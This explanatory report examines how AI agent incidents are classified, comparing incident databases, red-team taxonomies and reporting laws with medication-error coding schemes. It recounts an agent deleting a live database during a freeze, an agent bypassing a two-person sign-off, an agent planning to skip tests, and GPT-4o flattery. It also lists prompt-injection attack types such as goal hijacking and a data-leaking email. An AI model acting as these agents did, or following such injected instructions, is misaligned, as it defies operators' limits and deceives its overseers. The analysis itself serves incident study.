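An incident can have several modes, and the 695 incidents have 1,142 mode codes between them. The counts cover only publicized cases.

Five of the examples in the table are deletions: the photographs, two databases, the emails and the drive partition. Each illustrates a different mode, and none of the twelve modes is "deleted data", so anyone who wanted to count deletions would have to reread the incidents. A medication database with the same design would record that nobody could check the order in time, but not that the patient received the wrong dose.

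The modes are more useful to a designer. "No timely intervention" suggests a pause before any irreversible action, and "no effective repair" suggests a backup that the agent cannot reach. But this means they mix failure types, contributing factors and missing safeguards.

Totals from this collection and the registry also cannot be compared directly. About two-thirds of the 695 incidents involve low autonomy, and many of those concern chatbots that only talked, such as the ones on Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed therapists. The registry has 44 records of physical autonomous systems without generative AI, and hundreds of disclosures in which nobody was harmed. The crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data is in the registry, but Wang and colleagues would have excluded it because no real failure or harm followed.

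They also note that the two general repositories don't record how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the consequences. Most of this information would be in the agent's trace, and other researchers have built schemes for classifying causes from traces.

### Lists of what could go wrong

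Security teams need to know about failures before they happen, so their lists include failures nobody has reported yet. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The team drew on its own tests, then refined the list with colleagues and through interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

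A second edition followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after twelve months of attacks on deployed agents:

- *Supply chain compromise*: a plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
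- *Trust escalation between agents*: a compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and another agent believes it.
- *Visual attack*: an image or screen element contains instructions that a person would not notice.
- *Session context contamination*: information planted early in a session biases later steps.
- *Abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol*, a standard for connecting models to tools: for example, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.
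- *Disclosure of capabilities or architecture*: the agent reveals its tools, its system prompt or the rules for when it must ask a person.

The evidence has improved since the first edition, which Microsoft itself describes as largely forward-looking. But a tester's successful attack shows only that a failure is possible, and the tester was looking for attacks. Six of the seven new modes need an attacker, and the seventh can start with a simple question from a user. None covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, as Replit's did.

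New editions also affect counts. The first edition did not clearly separate goal hijacking from agent compromise. A team that coded hijackings under "agent compromise" in 2025 and under the new heading in 2026 would see a new kind of failure in its records, even if its agents had not changed.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) credits the list to hundreds of experts and links most of the ten risks to known incidents. The list names risks and countermeasures but is not a coding manual, so Kumar and colleagues wrote rules for applying it to their records. The table paraphrases the evidence those rules require.

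| Code | Risk | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited access |
| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or altered plugin, package, model or dataset |
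| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs where nothing should have been able to run it |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Someone fakes, alters or intercepts a message |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step |
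| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively, outside its intended role |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as their example of a rogue agent. But the agent apparently used ordinary database commands that its permissions allowed, so the deletion would also fit "tool misuse". The choice affects what a reader does next, because "rogue agent" suggests a fault in the model, while "tool misuse" more naturally leads the reader to ask why the agent could change a live database.

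The registry allows several codes per record, so this choice isn't necessary. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes, an average of just over two each, and 350 of the records have more than one. Like the overlapping types of medication error, multiple codes are better for finding similar cases than for counting them. For 175 of the records, the codes came from the rules alone, without an earlier label from a curator.

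### What the law makes companies report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The deadlines do not form a severity scale, since providers have more time to report a death than a disruption of infrastructure.

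The Digital Omnibus, whose amendments to the Act have been in force since 27 July 2026, does not appear to have postponed the reporting duty in Article 73. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force apply from 2 August 2026. The main postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The reporting duty therefore seems to be in force but to apply clearly to few or no systems.

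The European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline in the summer of 2026. In its draft guidance, the Commission (2025) seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, which would make the reports easier to combine later. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports under its wider supervisory powers. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, and the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

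California's SB 53 applies to the developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

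Under California's law, the developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, though an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026, while New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report.

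Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and only when the deception is directed at the developer. An agent that hid a deleted file from a customer would not qualify, nor would a dangerous command that an engineer stopped in time. The Replit deletion would probably not be reportable under any of these laws, because nobody was killed or injured and a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Even with perfect compliance, the reports would cover rare and extreme events and almost none of the harmless errors that make up most medication reports.

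### The schemes side by side

The table shows what each scheme records in countable form. A scheme may still cover a missing item in free text.

| Scheme | Unit | Source of evidence | Cause | Severity | Preventability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, basic record | Incident | Public reports | No | No | No |
| CSET taxonomy | Incident in that database | The same reports | No, but judges autonomy | Kind of harm, and whether it has happened | No |
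| GMF taxonomy | Incident in that database | The same reports | Yes, known or potential | No | No |
| MIT taxonomies and tracker | Incident in that database | The same reports | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, in the tracker | No |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | News stories that software clusters | No | Yes | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Reported incident | The reporter's answers | Yes, with contributing factors | Yes | No |
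| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Public sources | No | Kind of harm only | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | Public sources with a quotation | Yes: causal role and trigger | Realised or not | No, but records guardrails |
| Wang and colleagues | Incident, with one or more modes | Two repositories and their sources | Partly, within the modes | No | No |
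| Microsoft's failure modes | Possible failure | Tests by attackers, interviews | Mechanism of attack | No | No, but lists mitigations |
| OWASP top ten | Possible risk | Expert judgment, known incidents | Mechanism | No | No, but lists mitigations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | The provider's report | Likely cause, in the provider's words | Legal threshold | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Critical safety incident | The developer's report | Only through the four definitions | Legal threshold | No |

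None of these schemes appears to have a preventability field, although some come close. The registry records guardrails and whether the agent or attacker got past them, when a source reports this. The reporting form that Sidhu and colleagues propose has a space for known safeguards. Microsoft recommends measures against whole classes of failure, such as stricter approval requirements for actions that are harder to reverse.

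In each case the coder or reader learns about a safeguard, but nobody has to judge whether a specific measure would have prevented the failure. For the Kiro outage, a coder could record that the agent bypassed the two-person rule, but the form would have no place to record the judgment that the service would have stayed online without the inherited access.

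## How should causes be coded?

The NCC MERP taxonomy codes the type of an error, such as "wrong dose", separately from its cause, and agent failures need the same separation. Guessing the cause from the type is risky. For *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors reported 105 prescribing errors. The most common type was leaving out a drug, but the researchers found that the most common cause was a slip, in which a person does something other than what they intended. Forgetting ranked fourth of five causes. That ranking covers all 105 errors, so the ranking for omissions alone might differ. Still, a hospital that assumed the omissions came from forgetting and bought reminder software could easily have missed its main problem.

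### Knowledge, rules, actions and memory

A coder can classify a medication error by its context (the time, place, people and drug), by its mode (such as omission or repetition) or by the psychology behind it. In *Medication errors: definitions and classification*, Aronson (2009) prefers the psychological approach because it explains errors, while the other two only describe them.

The approach builds on the work of the psychologist James Reason. *What do family physicians consider an error?* explains that Reason used "mistake" for following a wrong plan. Failing to carry out a sound plan is a slip if attention failed, or a lapse if memory failed. Aronson and his colleague Ferner applied these ideas to medication and defined four classes. The table shows how each could lead to a patient with a penicillin allergy receiving penicillin. The first and last examples are Aronson's.

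| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based mistake | The person lacks a relevant fact | The doctor does not know that co-fluampicil contains penicillins | Teaching, or software that supports prescribing decisions |
| Rule-based mistake | The person applies a bad rule, or misapplies or ignores a good one | The ward's rule is to ask about allergies only on a first admission | A better rule |
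| Action-based slip | The person does something they did not intend | The doctor means to select another antibiotic and clicks on penicillin | Training, at least for errors of technique |
| Memory-based lapse | The person forgets something they knew | The doctor knew about the allergy and forgot it | Checklists, and systems that catch the error |

The remedies are not interchangeable. Teaching doctors which products contain penicillins would do nothing for the one who clicked on the wrong line.

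The weakness of these classes is that they depend on what someone was thinking. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a nurse described giving co-codamol to a patient whose prescription had just changed to codeine. She was busy and remembered that he had been on co-codamol since he arrived. The paper counts this as one of 16 slips and lapses among the errors that nurses reported. Only her recollection could show whether she misread the chart or read it correctly and then forgot the change, and it fits both explanations.

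She also reported that she was busy and that the prescription had just changed. Neither fact fits any of the four classes. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* codes such conditions separately, under the prescriber, the team, the task, the patient and the working environment. In that study, several of these conditions usually contributed to an error, and some errors fitted more than one psychological class. Aronson concedes that the psychological approach focuses on people at the expense of systems.

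### Layers of causes

Layered schemes try to correct this by asking about the person, the workplace and the organisation in turn. The best known is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation accidents. It has 19 categories of cause on four levels. The invented insulin case, in which a nurse read "6U" as 60 and gave ten times the intended dose, could have causes on all of them:

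- *Unsafe acts*: the nurse misread the order.
- *Preconditions for unsafe acts*: the ordering system was down, and the nurse was covering two wards.
- *Unsafe supervision*: a manager assigned one nurse to both wards.
- *Organisational influences*: the hospital had no plan for prescribing safely during an outage.

The last two are additions to the case. A coder could enter them only if an investigator had asked about the rota and the plan, and a short report from the ward would probably support only the first two levels. If a database contains no organisational causes, it may therefore just be because nobody looked for them.

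Other industries have since adopted HFACS, and *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* applies it to medication. Studies of whether coders agree come mainly from aviation, and their results are mixed.

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when organisations had changed the original scheme less. Two of the three reviewers had developed the scheme, although other evidence also supports a fairly positive view. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues), three trained analysts coded observations from heart operations at two hospital systems, and the kappas were 0.635 and 0.642.

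Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals at two-day training workshops and gave them 95 causes from real accidents to code, five for each of the scheme's 19 categories. They found the scheme reliable, both between coders and when coders repeated the task two weeks later. But the task was easier than real coding, because the coders did not have to find the causes in a long report. Each cause came as a ready-made statement, such as that a captain had kept fishing despite a forecast of severe weather. Even so, agreement on five categories fell below the researchers' threshold. These included skill-based errors, which correspond roughly to slips and lapses, and decision errors, which correspond roughly to mistakes. So even trained coders seem to struggle with the distinction on which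 the psychological classes depend.

Agreement falls as the codes become finer. Olsen (2011) asked four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists, who had trained themselves from a workbook, to classify the causes in 14 incident reports. The controllers agreed 64.8% of the time on which of four levels a cause belonged to, but only 36.1% of the time on which of 19 categories. The specialists agreed 56.4% and 34.5% of the time. Some of this drop occurs because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. If the controllers had used every option equally often, chance agreement would have been 25% for levels and about 5% for categories. Chance-corrected agreement would then be about 0.53 for levels and 0.33 for categories, so most of the drop remains.

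The US Department of Defense added a further layer of 147 fine codes, called nanocodes. An aviation nanocode under decision errors might be "pilot misdiagnosed engine failure". In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 military officers use this version to code an interview with someone who had been in a dangerous incident. The mean kappa was a respectable 0.75, but on average only 22.5% of the codes that officers selected as causes were selected by at least half the group.

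Both figures can be right because the study appears to have used free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement by the number of options. With two options, selected or not selected, chance agreement is 0.5 however rarely anyone selects a code. Suppose two coders each select ten of the 147 codes and have only three in common. They agree on those three and on the 130 that neither selected, so raw agreement is 0.90 and free-marginal kappa is 0.81. Ordinary kappa, which accounts for how rarely the coders select a code, is 0.25. That figure better reflects how far they agree on what caused the incident.

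Studies like this one led to a public dispute. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote to the journal that the review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell had misrepresented three of them as favourable. By his count, five of the six studies that specifically examined agreement between coders found the scheme unreliable. He said the Air Force had stopped coding its Class C and D ground accidents in October 2015 for this reason. Shappell replied that the nanocodes are not part of HFACS, and that the sensible response would have been to cut them and keep the framework.

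Shappell's reply is a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't help the people who have to use it. An engineer can act on "misdiagnosed engine failure" much more easily than on "decision error", so organisations will keep wanting fine codes. A reasonable compromise is to record the broad level for every case, add a fine code where the evidence supports one, and count only the broad levels until someone has tested how well coders agree on the fine codes.

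### A layered scheme for agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this way of thinking to agents. Their scheme has three layers, and for each they list the information an investigator would need. An important part of an agent is its scaffolding, the code around the model that assembles its inputs and passes its commands to tools.

| Layer | What it covers | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
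| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | A filter lets malicious text through | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | The user's instruction is vague, or a web page contains hidden commands | User prompts, the outside content the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
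| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | The agent overlooks an error message | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

An agent's reasoning text and actions can also provide evidence about the other two layers.

The four kinds of cognitive error follow the order in which an agent works. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or fail to realise that subscribers need regular billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one was available (decision-making), or leave out the error handling when it writes the code (action execution). They use these categories to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

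An agent's errors are easier to classify than a nurse's in one respect. If an agent fails to follow an instruction, a log of its inputs can show whether the instruction was still in the model's context. Nobody can check in the same way whether a nurse still remembered a new prescription.

Without such logs, though, coders may be unable to make the most useful distinctions. Ezell and colleagues tried their scheme on the crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. From public information, they could establish that the scaffolding had failed to stop the email and that an attacker's text had reached an inbox Copilot could read. They could not establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Developers might address the first problem by marking outside text more clearly, but that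 would probably do little about the second.

The evidence can also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If a failure comes to a repository's attention through a news story two months later, there may be no inputs or outputs left to request.

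The scheme has two gaps that matter for incidents like the Kiro outage, in which an agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. Ezell and colleagues discuss excessive access to tools in their main text, but their full list of codes doesn't include it. The list also has nothing like the top two levels of HFACS. A coder could record what the agent did and which tools it had, but not that a manager let agents inherit engineers' access or that the company never reviewed the practice.

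### Finding the cause in a trace

Other researchers derive their categories from traces. MAST, a scheme by Cemri and colleagues, covers multi-agent systems. It groups failures by whether they arise in the system's design, in coordination between the agents or in the checking of their work. For example, two agents with overlapping roles would be a design failure, and a checking agent that approved a wrong answer would be a checking failure.

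Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, ask a narrower question: at which step did the run become impossible to rescue? They collected 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including simulated retail customer service and the diagnosis of faults in cloud services. Annotators first marked every failure in a run. They then chose the critical failure, which is the earliest one from which the agent did not recover, and gave it exactly one of nine labels:

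1. failure to follow an instruction or plan
2. invention of new information
3. invalid tool call
4. misinterpretation of a tool's output
5. a plan that does not match the user's intent
6. too little information from the user
7. a request for which the agent has no tool
8. a block by a safety policy or access restriction
9. system failure, such as a lost connection

Choosing one step is helpful because agents make many errors that turn out not to matter. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents that browse the web and handle files, the annotators marked 295 failures, nearly seven per run. In an earlier dataset, the failure of one of these runs was attributed to a step from which the agents had recovered by switching to a different tool. The run failed because an agent later invented a problem with a file. A coder who stopped at the first visible error would have pointed the developers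 to the wrong step.

The difference between labels 1 and 5 is close to Reason's distinction between carrying out a sound plan badly and following a wrong one. Barke and colleagues separate the two labels by asking whether the plan was correct. A coder can often tell from a trace because agents tend to write their plans down. This may help explain why Barke and colleagues' annotators agreed so well (mean kappa 0.89), while coders using HFACS had trouble with the corresponding distinction.

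The restriction to one label is a bigger problem. The first five labels describe the agent's own errors, while labels 6 to 9 mostly describe its circumstances. If a connection fails and the agent invents the missing data, both matter, but the coder has to pick one. How often a label applies also depends heavily on the setting. A third of the critical failures in the retail tasks happened because the user gave too little information, but none of those in Magentic-One did.

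A more basic limit is that a trace begins when the run begins. In the Kiro case, the critical step might be the agent's decision to make the change that took the service offline. The earlier decision to let the agent inherit an engineer's access would not appear in the trace. Coding by critical step is therefore biased towards causes inside the agent, much as the psychological classes are biased towards those inside the nurse.

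### Separate fields for fault, symptom and root cause

Software developers' records of faults can show what happens when researchers code cause and type separately. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 public repositories of agent software. They sampled 385 of these and gave each three codes. The *fault* is the defect, the *symptom* is what someone observed, and the *root cause* is why the defect existed. In one example, the fault is a wrong setting for the language model, the symptom is an error in communicating with the model, and the root cause is an ambiguous configuration. The symptom is closest to what a medication coder would call the type.

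Shah and colleagues ended up with 34 types of fault, 12 categories of symptom and 12 of root cause. They could measure how often faults with a given symptom had a given root cause, which they call the "confidence" of the link, only because they coded symptoms and causes in separate fields. Failed login requests, for example, were strongly associated with code that handled expiring credentials badly. A developer who sees that symptom therefore knows where to look first, although the researchers point out that such links do not prove causation.

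The most common root causes were ordinary software problems, namely mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent relied on (21.9%). These figures can't be taken as shares of all agent failures, because the sample consists of problems that developers resolved, usually by changing code. It probably contains few cases in which a model simply ignored an instruction. Of the 385 items, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications, and none is an incident report from a deployed agent.

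### The Replit deletion, coded

The Replit case shows how much a coder can get from a brief public account. The table uses three marks. *Known* means a record supports the code, or the failure could not have happened without what the code describes. *Suspected* means the evidence points to the code but leaves another explanation open. *Unknown* means there is no good evidence either way. The codes are based mainly on the account by Wang and colleagues, and anyone with Replit's logs could improve them.

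| Field | Code | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure type | Live database deleted | Known | The founder learned of the loss after it was complete |
| Direct cause | The agent deleted the data during a freeze | Known | The founder had told it to change nothing |
| Cognitive error behind it | Observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution | Unknown | Requires the trace |
| Contributing factor | The agent had the power to delete live data | Known | It could not have deleted the data otherwise |
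| Contributing factor | The agent could run commands without approval for each one | Known | Kumar and colleagues coded this from public sources |
| Contributing factor | The freeze was only a written instruction, with no technical lock | Suspected | A lock might have existed and failed |
| Contributing factor | The system prompt or scaffolding gave the freeze too little weight | Unknown | Requires Replit's documentation |
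| Contributing factor | Training rewarded finishing tasks over obeying limits | Unknown | Requires training records and tests |

The unknown cognitive error could be any of four things. The freeze instruction might have dropped out of the text the model was reading. The model might have had the instruction but not treated the deletion as a change the freeze ruled out. It might have put another goal first, or run a command that deleted more than planned. Repeating the instruction would help only in the first case, and perhaps the second.

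Apart from the deletion itself, the only causes a coder can mark as known concern what the agent was able to do. These are also the causes that a customer or deployer can change without understanding the model. OWASP labelled this case "rogue agent", which amounts to a claim about the row marked unknown.

### Does the agent's own explanation count?

After the deletion, the agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". Coders may be tempted to code the cause from this statement because it reads like a confession.

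The sentence contains two facts, the deletion and the freeze, but the state of the database and the founder's messages are better evidence for both. It doesn't give a reason for the deletion or establish that the agent was considering the freeze when it acted. A model can write such a sentence afterwards from the conversation, especially if the user has just complained that it broke the freeze.

A nurse's explanation after the event has some of the same weaknesses, but medication researchers routinely rely on such explanations because they usually have nothing better. Investigators of an agent failure may have two better sources.

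One source of evidence is the reasoning text that the agent wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping tests was visible in its reasoning. They also warn that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its output, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A stated plan to ignore the freeze would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the agent had that goal, particularly if it then followed the plan. The absence of such a plan would be much weaker evidence that it had no such goal.

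The other is replay, in which investigators run the agent again many times from just before the deletion, with the same model version, settings and environment. If the agent deleted the database in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 2 of 100 when the freeze instruction was repeated immediately before that step, this would be good evidence that it had been overlooking the instruction. Hospitals cannot replay a nurse's error in this way. Replay requires access that companies may be unwilling to give, and a simulated database that behaves like the lost one.

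These considerations suggest that coders can use an agent's explanation after the event to code a cause as suspected, but never as known. They can also use reasoning text from before the action to code a cause as suspected, and can code it as known only if the logged actions or a replay confirm it.

### Do codes break up what belongs together?

Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, argues that some of the problems with cause codes come from classification itself, so better categories will not remove them. In his example, a doctor's ordering software lets the same drug order through twice, and someone notices before the patient is harmed. Depending on the scheme, a coder could call this a medication error, a user error, a workflow problem or a software design flaw. Jabin thinks each of these labels leaves out the main point, which is how the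 screen, the routine and the doctor's habits combined to produce the second order.

He identifies four things that codes tend to lose:

- *Interaction*: a list of separate factors hides how they depended on one another.
- *Time*: the code captures the moment when someone noticed the error, but not the months of workarounds before it.
- *Scale*: if the same software causes duplicate orders on ten wards, the database may show ten unrelated incidents.
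- *Design*: "use error" becomes a routine label that puts the blame on whoever touched the system last.

All four apply to agents. "Agent error" could easily become as routine a label as "use error", and one faulty configuration can affect thousands of users. Interaction is probably the hardest to handle. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI thought several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem. A coder who listed the changes as separate causes would suggest that each was a fault, when possibly none was.

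The usual reply, which answers part of the objection, is to allow several causes per incident and to keep the written account next to the codes. Coders then don't have to choose between the doctor and the software, and readers can consult the account to see how the two interacted. Adding dates helps preserve the timing that codes leave out. For example, the record of the Kiro outage could include when the agent received its access as well as when the service failed.

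But a list of causes does not show how they combined. The Kiro outage would be coded "inherited access" and "bypassed sign-off" whether either one alone could have caused it or both were needed. A coder could add a sentence on how the causes were connected, such as "the inherited access made it possible to bypass the sign-off". Such sentences are hard to count, but they would stop a later reader from treating the causes as independent.

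Jabin would keep classification, which he calls indispensable for surveillance and learning. He argues from a simplified example, without new data, so his article does not establish how often codes have led a hospital to the wrong remedy. Methods such as AcciMap, which model how factors at different levels of a system influenced one another, are closer to what he has in mind. But according to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), little is known about how reliably analysts apply them, so two careful analysts might draw quite different maps of the same outage.

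## How should severity be coded?

A company can use cause codes to find what to fix and severity codes to decide what to fix first. Those priorities depend heavily on whether coders record the harm a failure caused or the harm it could plausibly have caused.

### One error, three letters

In the invented insulin case, the doctor's "6U" is equally unsafe whatever happens next, but the error's category on NCC MERP's index depends on what follows. The patient recovered from the tenfold overdose, so the error is category E. She might have died if nobody had checked on her until morning, and the error would then have been category I. If a pharmacist had queried the order in time, it would have been category B.

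The index rates outcomes, so it is useful for counting the patients harmed by errors but a poor guide to which errors deserve attention. A hospital that investigated only categories G to I would study the abbreviation in one version of the story and ignore it in the other two. The outcome categories also do little to rank the errors that cause no harm, which are the majority. A hospital could use a rating of potential severity to identify which of these errors would often have been fatal.

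The drawback is that coders have to imagine what might have happened. Almost any large overdose could kill some patient, so coders who consider the worst case will rate nearly everything as severe, while coders who consider the most likely outcome will not. A scheme has to state which outcome coders should rate.

Many studies do not state whether they rated actual or potential harm. Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019), in *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, found almost 50 tools for rating harm from medication errors. Each tool suits either actual or potential harm, but researchers often use it for the other. They have used NCC MERP's index for both, and some have reported only "error severity", a term that Gates and colleagues consider misleading because it could mean either. Adapting the index is less of a problem when a study explains the change.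 The protocol of a British study of drips and infusions, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, explains that its version rates how likely an error was to harm the patient if nobody had intercepted it, so readers can see that its ratings should not be combined with those from other studies.

### Scoring harm that did not happen

Dean and Barber (1999), in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, asked 30 health professionals from four British hospitals to score 50 errors for their potential outcome. A score of 0 meant no potential effect, and 10 meant that the error would result in death. An error's severity was the mean of its scores. To test whether the scores were related to real harm, Dean and Barber included 16 published cases whose outcomes they knew, and they concluded that the method was valid.

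Judges can score the same error consistently only if they imagine the same situation. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, which used this scale, told its judges to assume that the error reached the patient, that it happened only once, that the ward otherwise followed its standard procedures, and that the patient's other drugs did not matter unless the case description mentioned them. If judges were not told that the error happened only once, one might picture a single wrong dose and another a week of wrong doses.

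Some researchers then convert the mean scores into categories. The Brazilian study *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* classed a mean below 3 as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. Categories make results easier to read, but near a boundary, a small disagreement between judges can change the category. If single judges are typically off by two points, the mean of four judges is typically off by one, and a medication error with a true score of 6.5 would be classed as severe about three times in ten.

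Gates and colleagues developed a different scale, the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC). It has five levels, which the table paraphrases. Coders rate potential harm and actual harm separately, using the same levels for both.

| Level | Harm | Care required | Extra time in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | None | No change | None |
| 1, minor | Minor and temporary | Perhaps monitoring | None, or less than a day |
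| 2, moderate | Minor and temporary | Monitoring and a small addition, such as a blood test | Little, probably less than a day |
| 3, serious | Major but temporary, or minor and permanent | A high level of care, such as an antidote | A day or more |
| 4, severe | Life-threatening, fatal, or major and permanent | A high level of care, such as an antidote or intensive care | More than a day |

To rate potential harm, a panel assumes that nobody detected the error and that it reached the patient. The panel can ignore the individual patient and consider what harm the error would be expected to cause anyone. To rate actual harm, the panel has to consider the patient's age, other illnesses and general condition. Gates and colleagues recommend at least three panel members from several professions, who discuss each case and decide by majority.

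The insulin overdose would clearly be level 4 for potential harm. Its level for actual harm is harder to settle. The glucose drip resembles an antidote, which points to level 3, but the patient went home on the planned day, which points to level 2. Because the levels combine harm, treatment and time in care, two careful panels could prioritize different factors and choose different levels. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that the tool still needed validation.

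Rating both potential and actual severity is also slow. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, needed 12 panel meetings to judge actual harm, even though the panel considered only errors with a potential severity of 3 or more. Limiting the work this way is sensible, but a study that does so cannot show how often apparently trivial errors cause harm.

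### How well do coders agree?

The best-known test of NCC MERP's index is *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*. In it, 101 MEDMARX users each coded 27 written scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each person the index alone, a paper version of the decision path or a computer version. Overall kappa was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81), and neither version of the path made a difference to agreement. When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74 (0.56 to 0.90).

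The merged index is more reliable but distinguishes fewer levels of severity. According to Gates and colleagues, it combines C with D, and E with F and H. Combining C and D loses little, because the patient was unharmed in both. But H is for patients who needed an intervention to stay alive, so the index puts a woman whom doctors had to intubate in the same group as one who needed a glucose drip.

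The scenarios were probably also easier to code than real errors, because a written scenario can include every fact the coder needs. Gates and colleagues describe another study in which pharmacists and physicians applied the index to 30 errors found in patients' charts, and kappa was below 0.4. Charts often omit what happened to the patient afterwards. If nobody noticed the error at the time, nobody will have monitored its effects, so mild harm is especially likely to go unrecorded.

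Researchers in New Zealand found even lower agreement (Kunac, Reith and colleagues, 2006, *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*). Three health professionals independently rated the seriousness of events among children in hospital on a seven-point scale, and kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. It reached 0.50 when the researchers reduced the scale to "serious" and "not serious". They concluded that trained reviewers can reliably assess seriousness, but that seems too strong a conclusion from a kappa of 0.50 on a two-way choice.

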